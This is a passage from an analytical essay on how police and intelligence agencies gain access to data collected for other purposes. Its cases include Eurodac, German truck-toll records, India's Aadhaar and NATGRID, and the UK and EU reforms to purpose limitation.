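In a real case from 2002 that resembles the arson example, investigators for the transport department gave the Social Security Administration the names of about 45,000 licensed pilots in northern California and got back a list of those who had claimed disability benefits. One was Stanmore Cooper, who had hidden his HIV infection from the aviation authorities but disclosed it when he applied for benefits. He lost his licence, pleaded guilty to a false statement and sued. A district court found that the agencies had broken the Privacy Act. In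 2012, however, the Supreme Court held that he could recover nothing for emotional distress, because the Act's "actual damages" cover only financial loss. An agency that unlawfully discloses benefit records therefore has little risk of paying damages unless the victim can prove financial loss.

In the investigators' defense, Cooper had deceived a safety regulator, and they needed few resources to find him. But they could find him only by checking tens of thousands of pilots whom nobody suspected.

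### Deemed compatibility in the United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of purposes that organisations must treat as compatible with their original purpose for the data, whatever it was. The list includes public security, emergencies, safeguarding vulnerable people, taxation, and detecting, investigating or preventing crime. These rules took effect in February 2026. Ministers can add to the list through regulations that Parliament must approve.

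Before the change, an organisation that wanted to help the police could set purpose limitation aside, but only to the extent that following it would be likely to prejudice the investigation. Now it only has to show that the disclosure is necessary for one of the listed purposes. Supporters can fairly argue that the list mostly covers disclosures that were lawful before, and that a nervous official who hesitates over a legal test may put a child at risk. The drawback is that officials no longer have to ask whether claimants would expect the disclosure, as Article 6(4) requires their EU counterparts to do.

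In the arson case, a British council could treat the police request as compatible without weighing any factors. It would still need a lawful basis and a legal power to disclose, and the Crime and Disorder Act 1998 gives it a broad power. The dispute would be about whether the disclosure was necessary. A careful council might offer to check a few named people and refuse to send the list, since the police cannot normally compel it to do so without a court order. But a council that sent the whole list could reasonably argue that it had acted lawfully.

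### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU is also considering a change to purpose limitation, though for research, not policing. The GDPR already treats archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics as "not incompatible" with the original purpose if safeguards are in place. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would make them compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)", so organisations would no longer need to weigh the factors in that article. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), which the presidency put to member states in June, contains this wording.

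The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that it weakens purpose limitation, especially alongside a wider definition of scientific research that could cover commercial AI development. To address that concern, the June draft requires research to be autonomous and to add to society's knowledge, but it also allows the results to serve commercial interests.

The amendment would not help the police in the arson case, because looking for a suspect isn't research. The GDPR's preamble also rules out using statistical results to support decisions about particular people. The amendment's indirect effect could matter more. A benefit office could give claimants' records to a team studying fire risk without first considering whether claimants would expect this use, and the police might later want the team's results.

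In the same package, the Commission also proposed that coded data should not count as personal data for a holder who cannot identify the people in them. The member states preferred to keep the existing definition, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Their June draft adds that if the holder passes coded data to someone who may be able to identify the people, the transfer counts as processing personal data. Police with access to the population register could often identify people in coded data, so under that draft a research institute couldn't treat a coded list of claimants as anonymous when giving it to the police.

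None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Negotiations between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on 7 December that talks in the Parliament had paused because of a split in the largest group, the centre-right EPP, so the February date now looks optimistic.

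### State exemptions in India and China

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 ties most processing to consent for a specified purpose or to a list of legitimate uses. Section 17 lifts most of these requirements, though not the duty to keep data secure, when an organisation processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence. It also lets the central government exempt whole state bodies from the Act on grounds such as national security and public order. In November 2025 the government set a timetable that delays most of the Act's obligations until May 2027.

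In the arson case, an officer in charge of an Indian police station could order the housing office to produce the list. The criminal procedure code requires only that the officer consider the document "necessary or desirable" for the investigation. Section 33 of the Aadhaar Act sets separate rules for disclosing identity data. Claimants could still challenge the order under the constitution. In 2017 the Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy and held that the state may limit it only by law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to that aim. A challenge might well succeed against a request covering a whole district, but claimants would first have to learn that the police had made the request.

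China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 includes purpose limitation. Organisations need a clear and reasonable purpose, and those relying on consent must ask again if the purpose changes. State bodies don't need consent for processing that is necessary to perform their statutory duties. They must stay within their legal powers and do no more than those duties require, but they needn't notify people if notice would impede the work. The Data Security Law of the same year obliges organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data to investigate crime. The agencies must first complete "strict approval procedures", which they administer themselves.

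A Chinese housing office would therefore have no obvious ground for refusing the list. As written, the necessity requirement looks much like its European counterpart, and a Chinese official could object that the police have no reason to suspect claimants. But if a Chinese state body breaks the data protection law, its superior or a government regulator orders it to correct the violation, whereas in Germany GFF could take the state of Hesse to a court with the power to strike down its law.

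## When lawmakers change the purpose

GFF could challenge Hesse's police law because Germany's constitution ranks above it. But many purpose rules are in ordinary statutes, which a parliament can rewrite whenever it has the votes. Lawful function creep happens when lawmakers rewrite the rules for an existing register to permit uses that were previously forbidden. One open amendment isn't creep in Koops's sense, but a series of them can be.

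Proposals of this kind are common. In October 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's state governments, asked for domestic intelligence agencies to have direct access to the driving licence register for their threat assessments, according to heise online's *Bundesrat will Verfassungsschutz Zugriff auf Fahrerlaubnisregister geben* (2026). If that became law, the access would be legal even for the records of drivers who got their licences decades ago.

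### What a court can add

When two laws of equal rank conflict, the later one normally prevails. A clause limiting data to "only this purpose" therefore binds officials, police and judges, but not the next parliament. The clause is still useful because a security agency that wants the data for another purpose has to seek a public vote in parliament rather than request the data by letter.

Constitutional review also limits what the new law may say, though judges rarely forbid a parliament to change the purpose itself. They can review whether the law is clear, necessary and proportionate, and the German re-collection test requires more. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Data Retention Directive, which had made phone companies keep records of everyone's calls, partly because it set no proper limits on access by the authorities. A ruling can also change a bill before a vote. Vaterland's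 *Automatisierte Fahrzeugfahndung* reports that Liechtenstein's government is reworking a bill on automated vehicle searches because Switzerland's Federal Court ruled that police may not store non-matches.

### Eurodac before and after 2013

Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, began operating in 2003 to support the Dublin system, which assigns each asylum claim to one country. When someone applies for asylum in Belgium, officials check their prints against the database to see whether they have already applied in Italy or crossed the border irregularly in Greece. Applicants aged 14 or over had to give their prints, and the founding regulation gave police no access to them.

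The European Commission proposed police access to Eurodac in 2009, dropped the idea in 2010 and revived it in 2012. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that having the data was no reason to reuse them, and that the Commission had not shown why asylum seekers should be singled out. Lawmakers still approved access in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013). Its preamble states that the information in Eurodac "is necessary" for investigating terrorism and other serious crime and concludes that police should therefore have it, which assumes the point in dispute.

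Police searches began in July 2015, under fairly strict conditions:

- A designated police unit must send a reasoned request to a verifying authority. This body acts independently but may belong to the same organisation, and in urgent cases it can check afterwards.
- Police must first have tried their own fingerprint files, those of other EU countries and the EU visa database without identifying the person.
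- The case must involve terrorism or another serious offence, which means one on the European arrest warrant list with a maximum sentence of at least three years.
- The search must be necessary in a specific case, with reasonable grounds to think it will contribute substantially. Systematic comparison is forbidden.

Europol, the EU's police agency, can also search Eurodac under similar conditions. The annual counts come from *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025* by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the database.

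| Year | Searches by national police | Searches by Europol |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 95 | 0 |
| 2016 | 326 | 0 |
| 2017 | 550 | 114 |
| 2018 | 296 | 10 |
| 2019 | 449 | 0 |
| 2020 | 206 | 2 |
| 2021 | 446 | 20 |
| 2022 | 1,491 | 53 |
| 2023 | 1,592 | 517 |
| 2024 | 858 | 1,129 |
| 2025 | 362 | 741 |

These are small numbers for a database of 7.1 million fingerprint sets. The 2025 searches made up less than 0.1 per cent of the year's traffic. Only nine countries searched, and Germany and Austria made 323 of the 362 national searches. Those 362 searches produced 35 hits. Hungary's six searches produced 16 of them, so one search can evidently match several records.

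The conditions seem to have kept police use exceptional, which critics of the 2013 change should acknowledge. But officials can also use a low count to argue for loosening the conditions. Naarttijärvi observes in Verfassungsblog that safeguards tend to be rolled back when officials blame them for a power's limited results.

As a further safeguard, the 2013 regulation required the system to block a person's record from police searches three years after a country granted that person protection. eu-LISA counted about 1.6 million blocked records in 2025.

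### The 2024 regulation and shared databases

The European Union's 2024 regulation, which has applied since June 2026, turns Eurodac into a general migration database. It lists ten purposes, including controlling irregular immigration, protecting children and assisting other EU systems. Member states now take facial images as well as fingerprints, starting at age six, and add names, nationalities and travel document details. They also store records of people they find staying illegally, whose fingerprints they previously compared but did not store. Police can now search by name or document number, without a fingerprint.

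The regulation also connects Eurodac to the Common Identity Repository, a shared store of identity data provided for in 2019 EU legislation. The data comes from several databases, and nearly all of it is about people who aren't EU citizens. In a serious criminal case, police can search the repository to check whether a person appears in Eurodac. The search returns only a flag, and police must still meet Eurodac's own conditions to open the record. But from the flag alone, they can infer that the person has probably sought asylum or entered irregularly.

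The other change concerns ordinary identity checks. A member state can pass a law letting police fingerprint someone they cannot identify, for example because the person has no papers or refuses to cooperate, and check the prints against the repository. Police don't need to suspect a serious crime to do this. The conditions that kept searches rare after 2015 don't apply to these checks, so past search counts are a poor guide to how often police will use asylum data.

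### Germany's truck-toll records

Germany has charged heavy trucks for using its motorways since January 2005. Satellite-positioning units in the cab send the operator, Toll Collect, a record of which stretches a truck has driven and when, so the data could reveal a driver's movements across the country. The bill before the Bundestag in 2001 reserved the data for collecting and enforcing the toll.

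That wording failed its first test in court before the toll had started. In August 2003 a local court in Gummersbach, dealing with the theft of a container truck fitted with a toll unit, read the ban narrowly in light of the rules on telecommunications data and ordered the seizure of the toll records. The company turned to the federal freight office and the federal data protection commissioner, according to *Datenschutz bei Toll Collect* (2003). The commissioner suggested a clarification, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence ruling out any transmission, use or seizure of the data under other laws.

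In November 2005, two trucks ran over and killed a parking attendant at a truck stop, and the police could not identify the drivers. A month later, *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a paper by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, examined the ban in the new sentence. General data protection law would have allowed disclosure to prosecutors, but the toll statute overrode both that law and the criminal procedure code because it was more specific and parliament had amended it more recently. The service saw a possible constitutional problem only if toll records were the sole means of solving a capital crime, and even then it thought judges could not read an exception into such clear wording. Early in 2006, a regional court in Magdeburg also refused to let prosecutors use toll data.

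The federal government then tried to change the law. In July 2006 someone murdered an 18-year-old student in Kassel and left her body beside a motorway car park, and the evidence pointed to a truck driver. In October ministers told parliament that they favoured opening the toll data to prosecutors, and perhaps to police trying to prevent crimes, but had not yet decided which offences would qualify, according to the Bundesregierung's *Nutzung von LKW-Mautdaten für Fahndungszwecke* (2006). By then police had arrested a suspect through DNA links to other killings and a published composite picture. The civil-liberties group Humanistische Union objected, in *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*, that detectives had known only that the killer might drive a truck, and would have had to search the records of hundreds or even thousands of uninvolved drivers. The change never became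 law. In 2014 the head of the federal criminal police asked for data from a planned toll on cars. The EU's Court of Justice stopped that toll in 2019 for unrelated reasons.

The strongest case for police access to toll data came in 2017, when police near Freiburg arrested a truck driver on suspicion of raping and killing a 27-year-old jogger and of murdering a French student in Kufstein, Austria, three years earlier. Toll billing records from Kufstein, more than 50,000 of them, had put investigators on his trail, according to stol.it's *3 Jahre nach Mord in Kufstein*. German police had solved a German murder with Austrian records of a kind that German law would not have let them obtain from Toll Collect. The search also covered the movements of a great many innocent people.

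Thomas Strobl, interior minister of Baden-Württemberg, promptly demanded access to the German toll data, saying that data protection must not become an accomplice to capital crimes. The state's data protection commissioner, Stefan Brink, replied in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Für eine offene und sachliche Debatte zum Datenschutz* (2017) that parliament had adopted the ban only after the federal government expressly assured it that the data would not be used for policing. Justice ministers from the German states argued about the idea the same month. In the liberal FDP's *Mautdaten* (2017), the party's Wolfgang Kubicki called it unconstitutional and a breach of promise. The charge of a broken promise is fair, but the constitutional objection goes too far, since a narrow law limited to murder cases and requiring a judge's approval would have had a reasonable chance in court.

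The ban still appears to be in force. The Bundestag has since amended the toll statute, but a 2021 bill dealt with matters such as evidence in toll proceedings, and the 2025 amendments were intended to extend an exemption for emission-free trucks and regulate checks on drivers who register by app. According to Toll Collect's *Data protection* page, the law strictly prohibits passing customers' data to third parties.

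However, the ban protects only one company's database, and other companies also hold data on trucks' movements. On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed a law that lets Germany's foreign and domestic intelligence services require freight forwarders, garages, manufacturers and rental companies to hand over vehicle data, including routes and parking positions. *German secret services can now access sensors in cars* (Monroy, 2026) reports that the companies may not tell the people affected. The law gives the police no new powers, but intelligence officers can now get from freight forwarders much of the data that Toll Collect would have to refuse them.

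### Does a vote settle the matter?

Supporters of reuse can argue that parliament is the right body to decide. It set the first purpose, it answers to voters, and it has no right to bind its successors. After Kufstein, a voter could reasonably want the rule changed. An open amendment can also set conditions and require published counts, as the Eurodac regulation did. Singapore's parliament wrote limits into law in 2021 after police access to contact-tracing data caused an outcry. The toll case suggests that the outcome of such votes is not settled in advance, because the security ministers kept losing.

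This argument works well against officials who quietly extend a system on their own, but less well for people who handed over their data under the old rule. In Brink's account of the toll ban, for example, the government's assurance helped win the votes for collecting the data, and a later majority would keep the data and drop the assurance. Asylum seekers fared worse. The original Eurodac rules blocked the records of recognised refugees. On 20 July 2015 the new regulation unblocked them, and police could search the records of anyone granted protection within the previous three years.

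Lawmakers could avoid this by applying a new purpose only to data collected afterwards. Police would lose little with toll records, most of which the operator must delete promptly. For Eurodac, which keeps asylum applicants' prints for ten years, police would have waited until 2025 for full coverage. The delay would have left some cases unsolved, but lawmakers could at least have weighed that harm. Even with notice, applicants would have had no choice, because they cannot claim asylum without giving fingerprints. A Université Côte d'Azur summary of the 2024 regulation lists the lack of consent among the criticisms and treats it as a breach of the GDPR. This legal argument is weak, since authorities may process data under a statute without consent. But because applicants have no choice, the statute has to be fair to them.

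Asylum seekers also can't vote in national or European Parliament elections, while German hauliers can vote and have trade associations that represent them. Two cases can't prove that votes explain the difference, since fingerprints are also more useful than toll records in most investigations. Still, it seems unlikely that a parliament would give police access to its own voters' fingerprints this easily. Germany stores its citizens' fingerprints on their identity cards but keeps no central database of them for police to search.

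Every parliament makes laws for people who cannot vote, such as children and tourists. This makes the courts more important, because they can ask whether a state would treat its own citizens the same way. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice considered that question for Germany's central register of foreigners, after Heinz Huber, an Austrian living in Germany, had demanded the deletion of his data. Germany had no comparable register of Germans. The judges held that the fight against crime concerns offenders of every nationality, so using the register for that purpose discriminated against citizens of other EU countries. Huber won because he was an EU citizen, so the ruling does not protect people from outside the EU, such as a Syrian whose data is in Eurodac.

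Voters may also have a selfish reason to care. Clara Bünger, a Left party member of the Bundestag, fears that Germany's interior minister is testing the most serious intrusions on asylum seekers before extending them to everyone, junge Welt reports. She was criticising a plan to let the asylum office compare applicants' biometric data with material from the internet. Her fear has some support in Sweden, where surveillance powers first applied to a handful of foreigners and were later widened.

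## Aadhaar and the linking of records through one number

Unlike Germany's identity cards, India's Aadhaar scheme keeps the fingerprints of more than a billion people in one central database. It also gives each person a 12-digit number, which benefit offices, banks and the tax authority copy into their own files. The government built Aadhaar to deliver food and money to poor people while preventing anyone from claiming twice. Police would like to search the fingerprints, which Indian law mostly prevents. They can also use the number to link records in other registers, which the law does much less to stop.

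### What the database holds

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a government body founded in 2009, runs Aadhaar. When people enrol, staff record their name, date of birth, gender and address, take a photograph, and scan ten fingerprints and both irises. A phone number and an email address are optional. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 bars UIDAI from collecting religion, caste, income or medical history, so the central database contains little information about people's lives.

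Before issuing a number, UIDAI compares the new person's biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled, to make sure nobody gets two. Later checks, which UIDAI calls authentication, are one-to-one. For example, a customer at a ration shop gives her number and presses a finger on a reader, and the database returns yes or no.

UIDAI logs the time of each Aadhaar check, the organisation that requested it and the result. The Aadhaar Act forbids UIDAI to record the purpose, and in 2018 the Supreme Court limited storage of the logs to six months. The logs can still help to find someone. For example, if one state's food department checks a man's fingerprint every month until March and another state's department does so from April, he has probably moved.

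### Seeding

Officials call adding Aadhaar numbers to existing records "seeding". Welfare departments seeded their lists of pensioners, ration-card holders and rural labourers first. In 2017 the government told banks and phone companies to do the same for all their customers. The Supreme Court ended both requirements in 2018, but by then a great many customers had complied. Taxpayers must still link Aadhaar to their tax number, and many benefits go only to bank accounts linked to Aadhaar.

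Land registers are being linked to Aadhaar more slowly. Several states invite owners to add their Aadhaar number to a plot's record. The agriculture ministry has also issued tens of millions of farmers an ID that links their Aadhaar identity to the land they farm.

Justice Chandrachud, who dissented from the 2018 judgment, warned that putting the same number in every database allows the databases to be linked. Some countries avoid this by giving each person a different identifier in each sector.

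### Finding one woman in three registers

Suppose an investigator has a woman's ration-card entry and wants to find her in the land and phone registers, which each list 100,000 women. The entries below are invented.

| Register | Name | Husband | Ward | Year of birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ration card | K. Lakshmi | Ramesh | 4 | 1979 |
| Land | Kolli Laxmi | K. Ramesh | 4 | not recorded |
| Phone | Lakshmi Kolli | not recorded | 7 | 1979 |

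Without a shared number, software has to compare whatever fields both registers contain. Suppose one woman in 100 has a name that sounds like Lakshmi, one in 50 has a husband called Ramesh, and one in 20 lives in ward 4. If these facts are independent, a stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of fitting all three (100 × 50 × 20). The land register should therefore contain about one stranger who fits, in addition to the right woman. If the software picks at random among the entries that fit, it will be wrong more than a third of the time.

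She is harder to match in the phone register because she has moved since buying the phone, which leaves only her name and year of birth to identify her. If one woman in 50 was born in 1979, a stranger matches on both with a probability of 1 in 5,000, so about 20 strangers will match. Real names also cluster by community and neighbourhood, which adds more matches.

With the Aadhaar number in all three registers, the software finds both records by matching the 12 digits, even if the spelling of the name or the address differs. The last digit is calculated from the other eleven, so a computer can catch a single mistyped digit. It can't detect that a clerk has attached a valid number to the wrong person's file, and a detective is less likely to question that mistake than a doubtful match on names.

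Supporters of a common identifier can fairly say that it protects people, because a false match on names may lead police to visit the wrong person or an official to stop that person's benefits. But searching by number also takes so little effort that an agency can run searches on far more people.

### The legal barrier

Investigators sought Aadhaar fingerprints before the scheme had its own statute. After a seven-year-old girl was raped at her school in Goa in 2013, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the federal detective agency, wanted to compare fingerprints from the scene with those of everyone enrolled in Goa. A local magistrate agreed, and the Bombay High Court asked for an expert opinion on whether the comparison was feasible. UIDAI appealed, and in March 2014 the Supreme Court restrained it from giving anyone's biometrics to another agency without that person's written consent.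 The order blocked the CBI's request, even though public sympathy was with the police.

Section 33 of the 2016 Act made two exceptions to the Act's general duty of confidentiality. One allowed a district judge to order disclosure after hearing UIDAI, but not the person concerned. The other allowed a civil servant of joint secretary rank to order it for national security. In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld most of the Act by four votes to one, but it required a hearing for the person concerned under the first exception and struck down the second. The majority would have accepted a national security exception if a more senior official made the decision and a judge, preferably from a High Court, took part.

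Parliament rewrote both exceptions in 2019. Under section 33(1), only a judge of a High Court or a higher court can now order disclosure, and must first hear both UIDAI and the holder of the number. The judge cannot order the release of "core biometric information", which means fingerprints, iris scans and any similar attribute that regulations add. Photographs are not included, so a court can order their release along with the name, address and authentication logs.

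Under section 33(2), a secretary, the top civil servant in a ministry, can direct disclosure for national security. Three other senior civil servants must review the direction before it takes effect. It lasts three months and can be extended once for another three. Parliament had raised the rank of the official who can give the direction, as the Court wanted, but had not required a judge's involvement, which the Court had also called for.

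### What police asked for and got

In 2023, police in Bengaluru were investigating the murder of an unidentified woman, aged between 25 and 30, whose body had been found in a canal. They asked UIDAI to match her fingerprints, but it refused to do so without a High Court order. The police applied for one, and the Karnataka High Court dismissed the application in *The State By Police Inspector vs Ministry Of Electronics And Information Technology* (2025).

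UIDAI had told the judge that it doesn't collect fingerprints to a forensic standard, that authentication needs a live finger and a known Aadhaar number, and that nobody can search the database by fingerprint alone. The judge accepted this and also cited privacy and security. If the police ever found the woman's Aadhaar card, UIDAI would have to tell them how it had been used.

UIDAI's account of its technology was incomplete, because it does search the whole database whenever somebody enrols. In 2022 staff at a home in Nagpur tried to enrol a disabled young man who had turned up at the city's railway station six years earlier. The system kept rejecting him as a duplicate, and UIDAI used his earlier enrolment to trace his family in Bihar. Prints from a corpse are much poorer than ten live scans, so a search in the Bengaluru case might have failed anyway, but a refusal based on the limits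 of software no longer holds once the software improves.

The statute offers a firmer ground for refusing the search. Section 29 bans disclosing core biometrics or using them for anything except issuing numbers and authenticating people. The High Court exception lifts neither ban, so the judge probably couldn't have ordered the search even if it had been easy. He quoted section 29 but rested his decision mainly on the technical problem.

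Identifying a murder victim is about the hardest case for the ban, since she would presumably want police to identify her. But a tool that can identify her from her fingerprints could also identify a demonstrator from prints on a discarded bottle.

A landowner near Visakhapatnam, in Andhra Pradesh, discovered that somebody had obtained an Aadhaar card in his name and used it to register two land sales in 2021. He requested the card's details, including the biometrics, under freedom of information law. Officials refused on privacy grounds, and the police did not seek the data. A judge dismissed his petition in December 2025 for that reason.

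Two appeal judges reversed the decision in the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Shri Sitaramanjaneyulu Elaprolu vs The Union Of India And Others* (2026). They gave UIDAI three weeks to release the information to the police, as far as the Aadhaar Act permits. The order doesn't mention biometrics, but the Act doesn't permit the release of fingerprints or iris scans. Police could receive the photograph, which may be more useful if the impostor enrolled in person.

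The judges doubted that privacy was at issue, since the card was in the landowner's own name. They recorded no argument from the alleged impostor. Section 33(1) gives the holder of the number a right to be heard, and the holder was officially the landowner, who was asking for disclosure.

In *The State of Maharashtra vs Unique Identification Authority of India* (2026), police asked for the documents an Afghan man had submitted when he enrolled in Aadhaar, his demographic records, and biometrics "as legally permissible". They said he had overstayed a tourist visa that expired in 2018, destroyed his passport and used forged papers to get an Aadhaar card, a tax card and finally an Indian passport. UIDAI did not object, and two judges of the Bombay High Court ordered it to hand over copies of all the enrolment documents within two weeks.

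The judges said they were making the order without hearing the man because the matter was serious. The Act has no exception for serious matters, so this part of the safeguard failed. The need for surprise can justify skipping a hearing when a suspect might run or destroy evidence, but the state had named this man as a party to the case in 2019, and the evidence was in UIDAI's own files.

The judges also told UIDAI, the CBI and police forces to "collect and preserve" the photographs and all biometric data of the man and his co-accused. UIDAI was to circulate their details to police stations and service providers in every state. These instructions are hard to reconcile with the ban on releasing core biometrics. But the order includes the words "in accordance with law", so UIDAI could comply by sending photographs and leaving out fingerprints. Other legislation also lets police take fingerprints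 from people they arrest. The judges invited the government to consider amending the Act so that investigators can trace and deport people faster.

Court orders under section 33 are slow. The Bombay petition took seven years, and the Andhra landowner won five years after the forged sales. UIDAI would normally have deleted the authentication logs long before either judgment, including any that showed where the impostor's fingerprint had been checked. Speeding up the procedure would help detectives more than loosening its conditions would.

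The restriction on sharing Aadhaar data also delays people who want police to verify an identity card. Prisoners in Delhi can wait for release after a judge grants bail while police verify the identity cards in their case. The Delhi High Court's *Court On Its Own Motion vs Director General Of Prisons* (2026) records UIDAI's position that section 33 stops it giving the data to investigators without a High Court order. The judges asked UIDAI's chief executive whether it could at least confirm by email that a card was genuine. This seems a reasonable compromise, because police would learn almost nothing they couldn't read on the card.

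### The national security exception

The Bombay High Court suggested that police should have used the national security exception from the start. The judges quoted the version of the exception that lets a joint secretary decide, a rank the Supreme Court had found too junior in 2018. If police followed that suggestion, an ordinary forgery investigation with a foreign suspect would go to civil servants instead of a judge.

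The Aadhaar Act's national security exception also lifts the ban on using core biometrics for other purposes, though not the ban on sharing them. UIDAI could arguably run a fingerprint search for an intelligence agency and pass on only the name it found. UIDAI told the Karnataka High Court that the Act prohibits any sharing or use of core biometrics, which is hard to reconcile with the exception's wording. As far as outsiders can tell, the exception is untested, but the Act doesn't require the government to publish how many directions it issues.

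### Checks that need no court order

Police can also scan the QR code on the card, which contains the holder's name, gender, date of birth, address and photograph, digitally signed by UIDAI. Scanning it doesn't involve the central database, so section 33 doesn't apply. Prokerala's *Assam Police becomes Northeast's first UIDAI-registered offline verification entity* (2026) reports that Assam's force is the third in India to register for offline verification. Patrols plan to use the scans in border villages, and officials mentioned "illegal infiltrators" among the people they hope to catch.

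Police in Gujarat use Aadhaar to verify the identity of industrial workers. Organiser's *Pratiraksha* (2026) presents the scheme as a "digital shield" against illegal labour. Organiser is a weekly close to the Hindu nationalist movement, so its praise is not evidence that the scheme works.

Scanning an Aadhaar card is less intrusive than searching a database, since the officer learns only what the card already shows. The law also requires the holder's consent, but a villager facing an armed patrol has little freedom to refuse.

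### NATGRID and the Population Register

Section 33 protects UIDAI's own records but does not stop an agency from finding the same person in other databases. The government's National Intelligence Grid (NATGRID) makes this easy by letting an officer query many databases at once. It grew out of the November 2008 attacks on Mumbai. David Headley, an American, had scouted the targets during repeated trips to India, leaving traces in visa, border and hotel records that no single agency held in full.

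This is a serious argument for pooling records, but a joint search would have exposed Headley's travels only if somebody had already thought to look him up.

The Wire reports that the government approved NATGRID by executive decision, without legislation. The Supreme Court's 2017 privacy ruling requires any intrusion on privacy to rest on a law, so NATGRID could fail this first requirement. The government might reply that ordinary investigative powers cover each request for data. According to Vision IAS's *‘Natgrid’, the search engine of digital authoritarianism* (2026), which summarises an article by the digital-rights lawyer Apar Gupta, no court has clearly ruled on such programmes.

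In December 2025, The Hindu reported that the Home Ministry had linked NATGRID to the National Population Register. Vision IAS's *Govt. links intel grid to National Population Register* (2025), a digest of the report for civil-service candidates, reports that the register lists about 1.19 billion residents by family. It describes a NATGRID tool called Gandiva that performs entity resolution (record linkage) and face recognition, and can look up a suspect's relatives in the register. Vajiram & Ravi's *Linking NATGRID with NPR*, a second digest, adds that Gandiva can compare a suspect's picture with photographs that phone companies and other bodies hold for identity checks.

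Investigators can identify a person from an image of their face without UIDAI's fingerprints or photographs. Indian law protects fingerprints and irises most strictly, but cameras in streets and stations capture faces.

The Population Register lists everyone who usually lives in a place and was never a welfare database. According to the Census of India's *National Population Register*, officials first compiled it in 2010 and updated it in 2015 under the 2003 citizenship rules, which treat it as a step towards a register of citizens.

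Most residents would have had trouble telling the National Population Register from the census, because in 2010 the same enumerators collected details for both during the census's house-listing round. Indian law keeps census answers confidential and bars their use as evidence in court, but the register falls under citizenship law, which offers no such protection. Germany's Constitutional Court objected to a similar mixing of census and population-register data in 1983.

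Home Ministry officials linked Aadhaar numbers to the Population Register in 2015, according to The Wire's *Will the CAA Rules Unravel a ‘Chronology’ That Lets Loose an NRC-NPR?*, which relies on freedom of information requests. It is unclear how many entries carry a number or whether NATGRID users can see the numbers. If so, they could obtain this common identifier for a large part of the population without a request to UIDAI. The datasets that the Home Ministry urged states to use through NATGRID include Aadhaar, according to Vision IAS. UIDAI could not lawfully provide a standing feed of identity information under section 33, so the Aadhaar listing may refer to numbers that other bodies hold.

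NATGRID was meant for counter-terrorism, but its use has spread well beyond that. In a 2011 reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, a minister described it as a tool for existing intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. Ten central agencies had access at first. By July 2025, 11 central agencies and every state police force had access, and NATGRID was asking the states to use it more for ordinary crime, according to The Pioneer's *NATGRID asks states to use its database to control criminal activities* (2025).

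Officers now send about 45,000 requests a month, several times the total number of searches that national police forces have made in Eurodac since 2015. The figures aren't equivalent because Eurodac is a single database, but its conditions also discourage searches, while Indian forces are ranked by volume of use. Webindia123's *Tripura Police secures first position in usage of NATGRID* (2026) calls the small state's first place in June 2026 a "significant national distinction".

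*Centre proposes integration of toll monitoring centres with NATGRID* (Sultan, 2026) reports that NATGRID already receives data on electronic payments at highway toll plazas, and that the government is considering a closer connection so that agencies can track vehicles. German law still bars police from the equivalent truck-toll records.

In October 2026 the Home Ministry was also seeking sales-tax data. It argued that NATGRID needed the data to fight not only terrorism but also tax evasion, money laundering and online fraud, according to Business Today's *Who can access GST data?* (2026). In this case, at least, another body had to consider the request first: the GST Council, in which the central and state governments jointly set sales-tax policy.

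The system has some internal controls. Only officers of superintendent rank and above have access, each query is logged, and requests fall into three classes, with bank statements in the most sensitive. These controls are useful against a corrupt officer who looks up a neighbour, but not against a use that the Home Ministry itself wants, because the ministry runs the system and no independent inspector reads the logs. India's data protection act does not make up for this, since it exempts crime investigation from most of its limits.

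The Home Ministry appears not to have responded publicly about the Population Register link. Rediff's *Home Ministry Explains Use of Open-Source Intelligence for Security* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the ministry did explain its use of social media and other open sources, including AI for face recognition, and said that agencies gather no private or personal information. That assurance can hardly apply to the Population Register, since it is a register of families.

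### Samagra Vedika and land records

Software can link records without a common number, as it does in the southern state of Telangana. Police there first used record-matching software to identify criminals, and the state government then applied the same approach to welfare claimants under the name Samagra Vedika. The system matches people mainly by name, family details and address.

The Reporters' Collective (2020) describes a demonstration in Hyderabad, where an official typed in the names of a sports star and the star's father. Within seconds, 12 linked records appeared on a wall screen, including an address, a phone number, school exam details and a passport. The two names were enough to find somebody famous without an Aadhaar number, but they would be much less reliable for someone with a common name, such as K. Lakshmi.

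Officials use Samagra Vedika to check registers of vehicles, property and land for claimants who look too well off to qualify. One poor household in Hyderabad lost its subsidised food because the software mistook the husband, a rickshaw driver called Syed Ali, for a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered Telangana to recheck ration cards it had cancelled, and officials restored about one in thirteen of the first 200,000 or so cases they reviewed. Not all of those cancellations came from the software. Matching records by Aadhaar number would probably have prevented the mistake about Syed Ali, which is the best practical argument for seeding databases with the number.

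Whether claimants' data also flow back to detectives through Samagra Vedika is not publicly documented, though the shared technology would make it easy.

The central government once planned something similar for the whole country. The National Social Registry would have used Aadhaar to follow people as they moved house, changed jobs or bought property, so that officials could keep welfare lists current. Manoranjan Kumar, a former government economist who helped design it, told reporters he would not build it until India had better data security and stronger courts, because the state could otherwise misuse it.

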